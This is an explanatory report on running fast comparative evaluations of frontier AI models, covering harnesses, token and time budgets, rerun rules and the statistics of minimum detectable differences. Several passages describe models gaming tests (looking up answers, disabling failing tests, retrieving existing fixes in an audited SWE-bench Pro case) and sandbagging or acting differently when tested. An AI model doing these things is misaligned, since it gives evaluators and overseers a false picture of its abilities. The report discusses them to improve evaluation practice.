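# Evaluating several frontier AI models within days: what short evaluations can and cannot show

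## What a short evaluation is and which questions it is asked to answer

To evaluate an AI model, people give it a set of tasks, then record and score what it does. Developers, government institutes and independent research groups evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, to compare them and to look for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour. Much of this work has a deadline, and the evaluation window, from the evaluator's first working access to a model until the results are due, may last only days or weeks. In that time the evaluator has to set up the tests, run them, check the scores and write up the findings.

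*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". It also suggests that automated benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that software can score, may be particularly useful to organisations short of time or staff. Most short evaluations therefore rely on such benchmarks.

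### From a task to a score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example in which a model has to fix a website's login page that lets people in when they leave the password empty. The task consists of the faulty program, the instruction to repair it, and the criteria for success. One attempt by one model is a run, and the full record of what the model wrote and did during the run is the transcript. The transcript may end with a claim that the login now works, but that claim is not evidence of a repair, so the evaluator has to examine the program itself.

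The harness is the software that automatically gives tasks to a model, collects the answers and scores them. In the login example, it submits an empty password and checks that the program rejects it, then looks for the blocked attempt in the security log. Such tests cannot easily measure whether the new code is clear and well organised, so the harness may pass that part to a model judge, a second language model that grades the work against written criteria. Model judges are flexible, but their verdicts vary. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that when an unchanged judge graded the same answers twice on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, the total score moved by only about a point even though the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts.

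Suppose one model repairs the login in three of four runs and another in two of four. Their scores are 75% and 50%, but a different result in one run could make them equal. Evaluators therefore use many tasks and often run each one several times.

The model needs a scaffold to open files and test its repair. A scaffold is the set of tools, prompts and control loop that let the model act as an agent. Anthropic also calls this an "agent harness", so "harness" in a published result can refer to either piece of software. The score depends on both the model and the scaffold, so a model that fails with clumsy tools may succeed with better ones. Evaluators therefore spend part of their time on elicitation, which means rewriting instructions, changing tools and adjusting settings to get the best performance the model is capable of.

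One such setting is the sampling temperature. A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, drawing each piece from a range of candidates. A low temperature makes the draw favour the likeliest candidates more strongly. Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes some of the remaining variation to the way providers process requests in batches. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union.

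Evaluators also have to know which model they are testing. During and after training, a developer saves the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. Outside testers often receive a checkpoint before the developer has chosen which version to release. A snapshot is a released version whose identifier the provider promises to keep on the same weights. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the model behind an identifier stays constant for the identifier's lifetime; Anthropic lists "claude-opus-5-5" among its current identifiers. The promise does not cover aliases, which are names that a provider may point to a newer version at any time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the alias "chat-latest" points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI regularly updates it. An evaluator who sends the login task to an alias on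 Monday and again on Friday may have tested two different models.

### When evaluators have only days

The stakes are highest when testing happens before a release, because the results can still affect whether and how a company releases the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company has given outside groups early checkpoints since GPT-4, and that the groups working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested GPT-5 both with and without its safety measures. Testing with the measures shows what an ordinary user could obtain, while testing without them shows more about what the model could do if someone got past them. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a report by the US public broadcaster NPR, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, says that this testing does not get enough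 time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributes the rush to the companies' bargaining power, which he thinks lets them almost dictate terms to the evaluators.

Benchmarking on or near launch day has a different audience: customers and software developers who want to know soon how the new model ranks. On 4 September 2026, a day after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published an index that placed the new model behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and four points above OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such rankings normally cover the public version, with its safeguards in place.

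The last occasion for a short evaluation is a quick check after an incident or an update. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists changes that could justify testing a released system again, including a significant model update, a new tool such as web search, and an outside discovery that lets users get more from the model. User complaints can also prompt a check. Anthropic describes teams whose users say an agent feels worse after a change, and who can only guess at the cause because they have no standing set of tests. It recommends a regression test made up of tasks the system has reliably passed before. Scores should stay close to 100%, so a marked drop is a sign that something has broken. The result is easier to interpret than a new ranking, provided the evaluator kept the old tasks and settings.

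Speed matters on all of these occasions because makers replace their models within weeks or months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports figures from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Since February 2024 the lead on that index has changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Recommendations to customers change about as fast. In June 2026 OpenAI recommended GPT-5.5 to developers. In its changelog, it recommended GPT-6 on 7 October and GPT-6.2 on 24 November. A late result may describe a model that few people still use or that its maker has retired.

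Academic testing can fall far behind the best available models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best model publicly available when each paper's tests were run. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch's index, about a third larger than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because only 18.4% of the full texts gave a test date and the analysis had to estimate many of the others. Among the 746 papers with both a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Some researchers had also chosen a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was available, and faster publication would not change that.

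### Four questions that need different evidence

People use short evaluations to try to answer at least four questions, and a test that settles one of them may provide very little evidence about the others.

The most common question is which model scores higher on a given test. Answering it takes enough tasks and runs to distinguish the gap from chance variation, and smaller gaps require more. Anthropic advises teams that are starting to build an agent to begin with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes tend to have large effects. That advice does not apply to comparing two leading models whose scores differ by a point or two. A higher score also does not show that a model is better in general. NIST cautions that claims about an ability such as mathematical reasoning often do not match what the benchmark measures. Similarly, repairing more login pages than another model does not show that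 a model is better at other tasks.

Someone worried about misuse may instead want to know whether a model can do a given thing at all. One genuine success is enough to prove that it can, but the evaluator must read the transcript to check that the success is genuine. The International Network warns of models that search for the answers online, disable a failing test or find a solution file left in the test environment. One genuine success is also weak evidence of reliability. If a model repairs the login in 75% of runs, three runs will produce at least one success about 98% of the time, but all three will succeed only about 42% of the time. Evaluators write the first measure as pass@k and the second as pass^k, where k is the number of runs.

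Showing that a model cannot do something is much harder, since no number of failures rules out a success under better conditions. The test may be broken, which Anthropic observes is the usual explanation when a frontier model never succeeds in a hundred runs. The evaluator may also have done too little to draw out the ability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, so there is no clear point at which an evaluator has tried hard enough. A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that tests of behaviour set a lower bound on ability but no upper bound unless the model cooperates. This result concerns what a sufficiently discerning model could conceal and is not evidence that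 current models are concealing anything, but it does mean that a safety argument based only on failed attempts has to assume cooperation. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes treating scores as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin above them. After a week of failures, an evaluator can fairly report that the model did not succeed with a stated amount of effort.

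Measuring how often a model misbehaves takes many runs if the misbehaviour is rare. If a model does something harmful in one run out of every thousand, an evaluator who watches 300 independent runs has about a 74% chance of seeing no harm. The runs must also resemble real use, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws on earlier work that separates ability from propensity, the tendency to use an ability harmfully, and points out that completing a task once is little evidence of when a system will attempt it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that unexpected propensities often come to light only after deployment. The tests still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety group, told NPR that results are very hard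 to extend beyond the settings of the test, but he also saw fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

### What "the same result again" can mean

A reader who hears that a second test confirmed the first should find out what stayed the same between them. Repeatability means that the same team gets the same result again with the same setup. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* takes this definition from the science of physical measurement, where the repeats should also fall within a short period. Reproducibility means that another team gets the same result with the same setup. Robustness means that the conclusion survives a change of setup, such as new instructions, a different scaffold or another model judge.

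Not everyone uses these names in the same way. In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match other sciences. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) notes that research communities still use contradictory definitions. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), reproducibility means similar findings from the same model on new data, and robustness means similar findings from different models on the same data.

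Under any of these definitions, two tests can agree without producing identical numbers. ACM asks for agreement within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, with the main claims unchanged. For two models on the login task, that could mean their scores differ by a few points from last time but the same model still scores higher.

Repeatability alone is weak support for a ranking. A harness that misreads one model's answer format will put that model last every time. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) on mathematical reasoning, in which the order of the models changed with sampling settings, prompt format and hardware. A team can repeat its own runs in a short window if it has planned for them, and may have time to vary a prompt or two. Another team will find it harder to reproduce the results before a release, because few groups have access to the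 checkpoint and OpenAI requires its outside assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements. Other teams can try once the model is public, although the released snapshot may differ from the checkpoint the first team tested.

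## How a comparison of several models is run in a few days

Suppose a team has five days to compare four new models on 200 coding tasks, and wants to run every task five times on each model. One run is not enough, since Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that coding agents' single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Five days leave little time to learn how the test behaves, so the team should settle as much as it can before it has access to the models.

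### Fixing the question and the plan

The team begins by writing down a question that the runs can answer. "Which model is best at coding?" is too broad. "Which of these four models repairs the most of these 200 programs, if each attempt may use two million tokens?" names the tasks, the measure and the budget. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

In the analysis plan, the team then specifies the main score, which pairs of models to compare, how large a gap would matter, and which kinds of run to exclude. Four models make six pairs, so with five categories of task there are 30 possible comparisons. A team that chooses among them after seeing the scores will probably find a striking gap somewhere, even between models of equal ability.

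A safety test also needs a threshold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) aims to define in advance which results would put a model above a given level of dangerous capability. It also does its elicitation, such as tuning prompts, on a separate set of tasks, because tuning on the test tasks can make a model look more capable than it is. In AISI's early pilot scheme, automated tests took a few days, and quality checks and reporting brought the total to one or two weeks. A worrying result would trigger another week or two of testing with more manual work. A team with only five days should decide beforehand what it will do if it gets a worrying score on the fourth day.

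### Identical settings or each model's best

Evaluators also have to specify in the plan whether every model runs under the same settings or each runs under the settings that suit it best. A September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra shows how much this choice can affect the results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

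ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the benchmark, ran Astra in two ways. Its Standard harness gives every provider's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a shorter version. ARC Prize calls both setups harnesses, although they differ in their scaffolds.

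| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

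The amount of reasoning the tester allowed seemed to matter a great deal on the Standard harness but hardly mattered on the Provider Adapter, where every setting cost less. The adapter runs were also about 3.66 times faster, so the choice of harness affects both the score and how much testing fits into the available time.

OpenAI had already argued for the second approach. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the company investigated a poor result from GPT-5.6 Sol by reading the model's attempts. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while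 using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with both features, and it says that a test without them is a poor match for real use.

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness gives every model the same interface and so allows a consistent comparison across providers. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Whether a shared interface is the better choice depends on the purpose of the comparison. A customer choosing a product will want to know how each model performs with the features its provider supplies. A shared interface is more useful to a researcher who wants to separate the model from the software around it, though it may still disadvantage a model whose developer trained it to rely on something the interface lacks.

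Testing each model at its best is difficult because someone has to find its best settings. If a team spends three days tuning one model and an hour on another, part of the gap in their scores will reflect the difference in tuning. AISI lists how much tailored elicitation each model should get as a key question when time is short. A simple rule is to give every model the same number of tuning attempts on the same practice tasks.

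The team could also run both versions if it has the resources for twice as many runs. ARC Prize now does this and labels each result with its harness, but readers can still mix up the results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which TNW itself had published without saying that the scores came from different harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The gap on the same harness was therefore about 55 points, compared with the 92 that readers saw.

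### Limits on tokens, time and machines

An agent that gets stuck can go on working indefinitely, so the team has to set limits, and these can move scores too.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks with one shared scaffold and much larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens per run increased scores on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, by an average of 11.7 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, raising it from 64,000 to five million added 11.9 points. Scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench rose by only 0.3 points after a much larger increase, and scores on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose by 0.3 when the budget nearly doubled from an already large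 16 million.

The two large averages are imprecise, because the reported spread around each was nearly as large as the gain and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, since a run counted as a success if any one of up to 999 submissions was correct. In half the runs, the model learned after each submission whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A larger budget is therefore likely to help a user without an answer key less than the average suggests.

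Even so, a single small budget can distort a comparison between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models generally stopped improving earlier than the newer ones, so a low limit would hide part of the newer models' advantage. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range. This does not require a separate test at each budget. If run *i* ends with score *sᵢ* and first reaches that score after *κᵢ* tokens, the average score of *N* runs at a budget of *t* tokens is

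C(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × [κᵢ ≤ t],

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One set of long runs then gives a score for every smaller budget.

Time limits can penalise a model for its provider's delays. AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for the institute's evaluation software Inspect, distinguishes clock time from working time, which excludes waits for the provider. If a run has a clock limit of 45 minutes and spends 20 of them waiting, the model has only 25 minutes to work. If it does not finish, Inspect scores whatever it has produced, nearly always as incorrect. A limit on working time is fairer, but AISI advises setting a clock limit as well, because working time can be undercounted, which lets a run go on far too long. To handle stalled calls, McFadyen and colleagues instead allowed 90 minutes for each call to a model and reran every attempt that hit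 the limit.

The computing resources available to an agent also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark whose tasks an agent carries out with typed commands. Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied only the machine resources, across six settings. The strictest setting shut down the agent's working environment as soon as it exceeded the task's recommended resources. The loosest setting had no cap, and the score was 6 points higher than under the strictest.

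Giving the agents up to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes, and the score hardly changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose because the agents began to solve tasks they could not solve before. On one statistics task, some models start by installing many software packages and run out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. A tight memory limit could therefore favour one model over another even if all of them run on identical machines.

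The effect was smaller on the coding benchmark SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction on several of its own models but has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It advises treating leaderboard gaps below 3 points with scepticism until the set-ups are documented and matched.

### Preparing the harness

Shared software saves much of the work of building a harness. Inspect is a free, open-source tool that AISI wrote for itself and other evaluators. Its basic unit, the task, combines a dataset of questions or problems, a solver that produces the answers and a scorer that marks them. A team can use the same solver and scorer for models from many providers and apply the same token limit and retry rule to each model.

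Inspect also helps the team record its set-up. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) expresses a benchmark result as a function of the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting or agent protocol, the resource budget, the judge and the date. The team should record all of these, along with the full model identifier, the reasoning effort and the machine type. AISI's *inspect log* lists a command that exports a run's configuration from its log. Tasks in Inspect Evals, a companion collection of ready-made tests, have version numbers, and the collection's *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to install the exact code for an older version.

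Two teams could both use Inspect and still choose different scaffolds, budgets and judges. Some defaults also depend on the computer. With Docker, a common system for isolating an agent's work, the default number of environments open at once is twice the number of available processors. The working-time limit can also vary between providers, because for some of them Inspect cannot separate a successful request from the failed attempts before it.

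Before access opens, the team runs the full test on an older public model whose score it knows. Anthropic discovered its resource problem this way, when its Terminal-Bench scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the working environments, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. A team that finds such a fault on the first day of a five-day window may lose much of that day. The older model also provides a baseline. If the team runs it again alongside the new models, a different score may mean that the set-up has changed. A canary set, a small group of fixed prompts sent at intervals, can help detect changes in the provider's service.

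Once access opens, the team runs a small pilot to check what it could not test with the older model. Ten practice tasks on each of the four models make 40 half-hour runs, which can all finish within the first morning. The team looks at how long the runs take, how many tokens they use, how often each model refuses, and whether the scorer can read each model's answers. If the team changes the plan because of the pilot, it records the change before starting the main runs. It leaves the pilot scores out of the final result.

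### Working out the time budget

The main comparison runs each of 4 models on 200 tasks, with 5 repeats per task, for a total of 4,000 runs. At 30 minutes a run, that is 2,000 run-hours. With 50 runs going at once, the work takes 40 of the 120 hours in five days. The remaining 80 hours can run out quickly.

| Situation | Run-hours | Hours needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original plan | 2,000 | 40 |
| One full rerun after discovering a fault | 4,000 | 80 |
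| 20 of the 200 tasks take eight hours each | 5,000 | 100 |
| One provider allows only five parallel runs | 2,000 | 100 |

In the last case the total work is unchanged. Each model needs 500 run-hours, so the restricted model takes 100 hours at five runs at a time. The other three can share the remaining 45 places and finish in about 33 hours, but the full comparison still takes 100 hours. Buying more computers would not help. AISI's *Model Concurrency* identifies providers' rate limits, which cap how much a customer may request in a given time, as the main constraint on parallel requests.

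When a provider rejects a request, Inspect retries it after increasingly long pauses. The first pause lasts three seconds and the tenth about 25 minutes. If each pause is twice as long as the one before, the first ten add up to about 51 minutes, which is longer than the planned run. By default, Inspect also adjusts the number of simultaneous requests, reducing it by a fifth after the provider signals that the limit has been reached. The log records these changes, so the team can check whether one model's requests were restricted throughout the day.

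Long tasks started late can delay the end of an evaluation because a run cannot be divided among idle machines. An eight-hour task that starts in the last hour of the schedule adds seven hours to it, so the team should start the longest tasks first. It should also save the state of unfinished runs so that an interrupted agent does not have to start over. AISI's *inspect eval-retry* includes an option to do this at intervals, by default every 500,000 tokens.

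### Running the models side by side

A temporary fault distorts the comparison less if all the models run over the same period than if they run one after another. In the example, suppose a four-hour fault in the team's own system lowers the success rate by ten points while it lasts. If all four models run throughout the 40 hours, each loses about one point overall and the gaps between them stay roughly the same. If the team instead finishes one model before starting the next, which may seem simpler, each model gets ten hours. A fault that falls entirely within one model's turn then lowers that model's overall result by four points and leaves the others unchanged.

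A fault at one provider is harder to deal with because it affects only that provider's model. Interleaving still limits the drop in that model's score to about one point, whereas a fault during a ten-hour block for that model alone would have lowered it by four. Anthropic has observed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because response times vary with traffic, though it calls the observation anecdotal and has not measured the effect. It suggests running public coding evaluations at several times and on several days.

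AISI's *Parallelism* highly recommends evaluating several models at the same time. Each provider has a separate connection limit, so models from different providers do not use up each other's connections. Starting the models together is not enough for a fair comparison, though, since a fast model may finish on Monday while a slow one continues until Wednesday.

The team can instead divide the work into five rounds. In each round, every model attempts all 200 tasks once, in the same shuffled order, and no model starts the next round until all four have finished. The faster models will sometimes sit idle, which wastes significant time when one provider has a strict rate limit. But the runs cover the same period for every model, and if access ends after the third round, the team still has three complete sets of results for each. The team should also keep the total number of simultaneous runs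 within what its machines can handle, because AISI warns that too many working environments at once can cause instability and failed evaluations.

### Reading the transcripts and rerunning failures

A team cannot read 4,000 transcripts in a few days, since at five minutes each they would take more than 330 hours. It can read all the refusals and technical errors, the successes on the hardest tasks, and a random sample of each model's remaining transcripts. The reading should begin during the first round, while there is still time to repair a broken tool.

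The team must decide separately how to score refusals. According to AISI's *Handling Errors*, Inspect does not treat a refusal as an error by default, and it scores whatever the agent has produced. That is reasonable for measuring how useful the public product would be. If the team is testing whether the model has a dangerous ability, it should count refusals separately from failed attempts, because a refusal is little evidence either way.

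Successful runs need checking too, because scores alone don't reveal whether a model solved a problem or looked up the answer. The coding-tool company Cursor built an agent to audit transcripts from SWE-bench Pro, and concluded that Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful runs. After Cursor sealed off the programs' change history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus stayed ahead, and its lead grew from 12.4 to 19 points. Some of the fall may reflect the loss of ordinary documentation, and the 63% figure depends on the auditing agent's judgement.

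The team reruns technical failures under a rule it wrote before getting access to the models. The rule might allow two more attempts after a lost network connection or a provider outage, and none after a wrong answer or an exhausted token budget. Crashes are harder to classify because the model may have caused them. Suppose a model solves a task in half of its runs and crashes the machine in the other half by using too much memory. Rerunning every crash once would raise its success rate from 50% to 75%. AISI warns about this distortion and advises checking whether the results of retried runs differ significantly from the rest. If the team's own tools caused the failure, the team should rerun every affected attempt, including the successful ones, because rerunning just the failures can raise the score but not lower it.

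Some runs may still be missing at the deadline. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025, because of infrastructure problems. The missing 23 make up 4.6% of the benchmark, so the score on the full set could fall anywhere in a 4.6-point range. When several models have gaps, the team should compare them on the tasks that all of them completed, and check whether the missing tasks were unusually hard.

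The team analyzes the results with the program it has already tried on the older model's results. It first calculates the comparisons named in the plan, and labels any others as exploratory. If the team has found a problem in the transcripts that the plan does not cover, it calculates the result both with and without the affected runs.

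## Statistical theory and the differences a few days of runs can detect

By the deadline, the team has run each of its four models five times on each of 200 coding tasks. Suppose one model scores 60% and another 55%. On a different 200 tasks of the same kind, the order might be reversed. The team can estimate how large a gap its test will reliably detect before testing starts, when it can still change the plan.

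Much of the later work builds on *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary collection of similar questions. The evaluator wants to know the score the model would get on the whole collection.

### The standard error of a score

Miller writes a model's score on question *i* as

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ,

where *xᵢ* is the model's average score on that question over endless attempts, and *εᵢ* is the amount by which one attempt falls above or below that average. If a model repairs a program in 70% of attempts, *xᵢ* is 0.7. A success then has an *εᵢ* of 0.3 and a failure has one of −0.7.

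The overall score can be off because the sample contains unusually easy or hard questions, or because the model was lucky or unlucky in its answers. The two effects add up when expressed as variances, which are averages of squared distances from the mean:

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]) / n.

Here *n* is the number of questions, Var(x) measures how much the model's average score varies between questions, and E[σᵢ²] is the answer noise, averaged over the questions. The standard error is the square root of this variance. If answers are marked right or wrong, with one answer per question and an overall score of *p*, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that scores 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, is about 43% to 57%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

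When a model attempts each of 200 tasks five times, Miller advises averaging the attempts at each task first, then calculating the standard error from the 200 averages. If the tasks range evenly from ones the model never solves to ones it always solves, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points. Treating all 1,000 results as independent would give 1.6, which is too small because attempts at the same task are not independent.

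Lowering the temperature is a poor way to make answers more consistent, because it can replace answer noise, which repeated runs could reduce, with variance between questions, which they can't. Miller considers a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At a temperature of zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The answer noise disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is unchanged.

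### Questions that share a source

The formula for the standard error assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests break this assumption when they ask several questions about one passage, since a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for each pair of questions in the same group:

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

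The sum runs over all such pairs, counting each in both orders, and *s̄* is the overall average. If a model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On the reading benchmark DROP, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 from the simple formula, so each question gives only about a ninth as much information as an independent one. On another reading benchmark, RACE-H, clustering increased the standard error by only 10%.

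Coding tasks can share a source too. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with a standard formula from survey research. If each source supplies *m* questions, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same source. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems that generates many variants from each template, *ρ* was about 0.74. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a spread (standard deviation) of 2.7 points, but with ten variants each from ten templates the spread was 9.2. Ordinary 95% intervals then contained the true score only about half the time. These figures come from one small mathematics model.

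The correlation was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only as much precision as about 26 drawn at random. Clustered methods are also unreliable when there are very few sources. With two projects, intervals from resampling whole projects contained the true score 53% of the time. A team can instead estimate *ρ* from earlier results on the same benchmark. With ten public submissions, Qiu could predict the typical increase in spread to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects.

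### Comparing models question by question

Since both models attempt the same tasks, the team can subtract their scores on each task and study the differences. This is a paired comparison. Suppose that in one round of runs the models have these results:

| | Model B succeeds | Model B fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model A succeeds | 91 | 29 |
| Model A fails | 19 | 61 |

Model A solves 120 of 200 tasks and Model B solves 110, a gap of 5 percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent gives the gap a standard error of 4.9 points. The paired calculation gives 3.5, because tasks that are easy or hard for both models no longer add to the uncertainty. Without any extra runs, the 95% interval for the gap narrows from (−4.7, 14.7) points to (−1.8, 11.8).

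The interval still includes zero. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the 48 tasks on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 19 would occur about 19% of the time. Researchers usually call a gap significant only if this probability, the p-value, is below 5%.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, when each model answered each question once, the paired standard error of the gap between two models' scores was about the same as the standard error of a single model's score. A reader can therefore often judge a published gap from just the score and the number of questions.

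### How many questions a comparison needs

To plan a test, the team chooses the smallest gap it wants to detect and works out how many questions that takes. Miller's formula is

n = (z for significance + z for power)² × (ω² + σA²/KA + σB²/KB) / δ².

The terms are:

- *n* is the number of independent questions.
- *δ* is the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true gap that the test will usually find.
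- *z for significance* is 1.96 if the test may report a gap between equal models 5% of the time.
- *z for power* is 0.84 if the test should find a true gap of size *δ* 80% of the time.
- *ω²* is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' average scores.
- *σA²* and *σB²* are the answer noise of models A and B.
- *KA* and *KB* are the numbers of answers each model gives per question.

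In Miller's first example, the answers have no noise, *ω²* is 1/9 and the gap is 3 points. The formula gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 questions. Miller derives the 1/9 by assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, but a correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12 and about 727 questions, while 1/9 matches a correlation of one third. The larger number is safer for planning, but it still assumes the answers have no noise. If each model answers once per question and the noise is 1/6 for each, as in Miller's second example, detecting the same gap takes about 3,880 questions.

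The second example has 198 questions. Miller reports that sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points (the formula gives 13.3 and 7.6). The table applies the same assumptions to the team's 200 tasks and to larger sets.

| Questions | Answers per question | Answers per model | Minimum detectable difference |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
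| 200 | 1 | 200 | 13.2 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 8.4 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 7.5 points |
| 200 | unlimited | unlimited | 6.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 4.7 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 4.2 points |

Repeats stop helping because they reduce only the answer noise. The same 200 questions may happen to suit one model better than the other, and repeating them does not change *ω²*. New questions reduce both kinds of uncertainty, so 1,000 questions answered once give a more precise comparison than 200 questions answered any number of times. But good questions are expensive to write, and a team with only 200 will have to use repeats.

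The limit on what repeats can achieve applies only to claims about other, similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls performance on the wider population of questions "generalized accuracy" and performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy". Repeats can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as the evaluator likes, and two models may differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the wider population. NIST demonstrates generalized linear mixed models for estimating generalized accuracy. These statistical models estimate the AI models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. They gave narrower intervals in tests with 22 AI models, but they require more assumptions about the data.

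Wang's measurements suggest that repeats are often more useful than Miller's example implies. In paired comparisons, answer noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers. If the ratio is exactly half on the team's coding tasks, and total noise follows Wang's rule of thumb, the minimum detectable difference at a score of 50% is about 10 points with one run per task and 6 with five. The smallest gap between two models that the team's plan would reliably find is then somewhere between 6 and 8 points, so the plan could easily miss a true gap of 5.

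Some published thresholds can look smaller because they don't account for statistical power. For the 164 questions of the coding benchmark HumanEval, Wang puts the gap needed for a p-value below 0.05 at 11 points without pairing or averaging, and at 2 to 4 points with both. A true gap exactly at the threshold would reach significance only about half the time, and would have to be about 1.4 times as large to reach it 80% of the time.

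### Comparing more than two models

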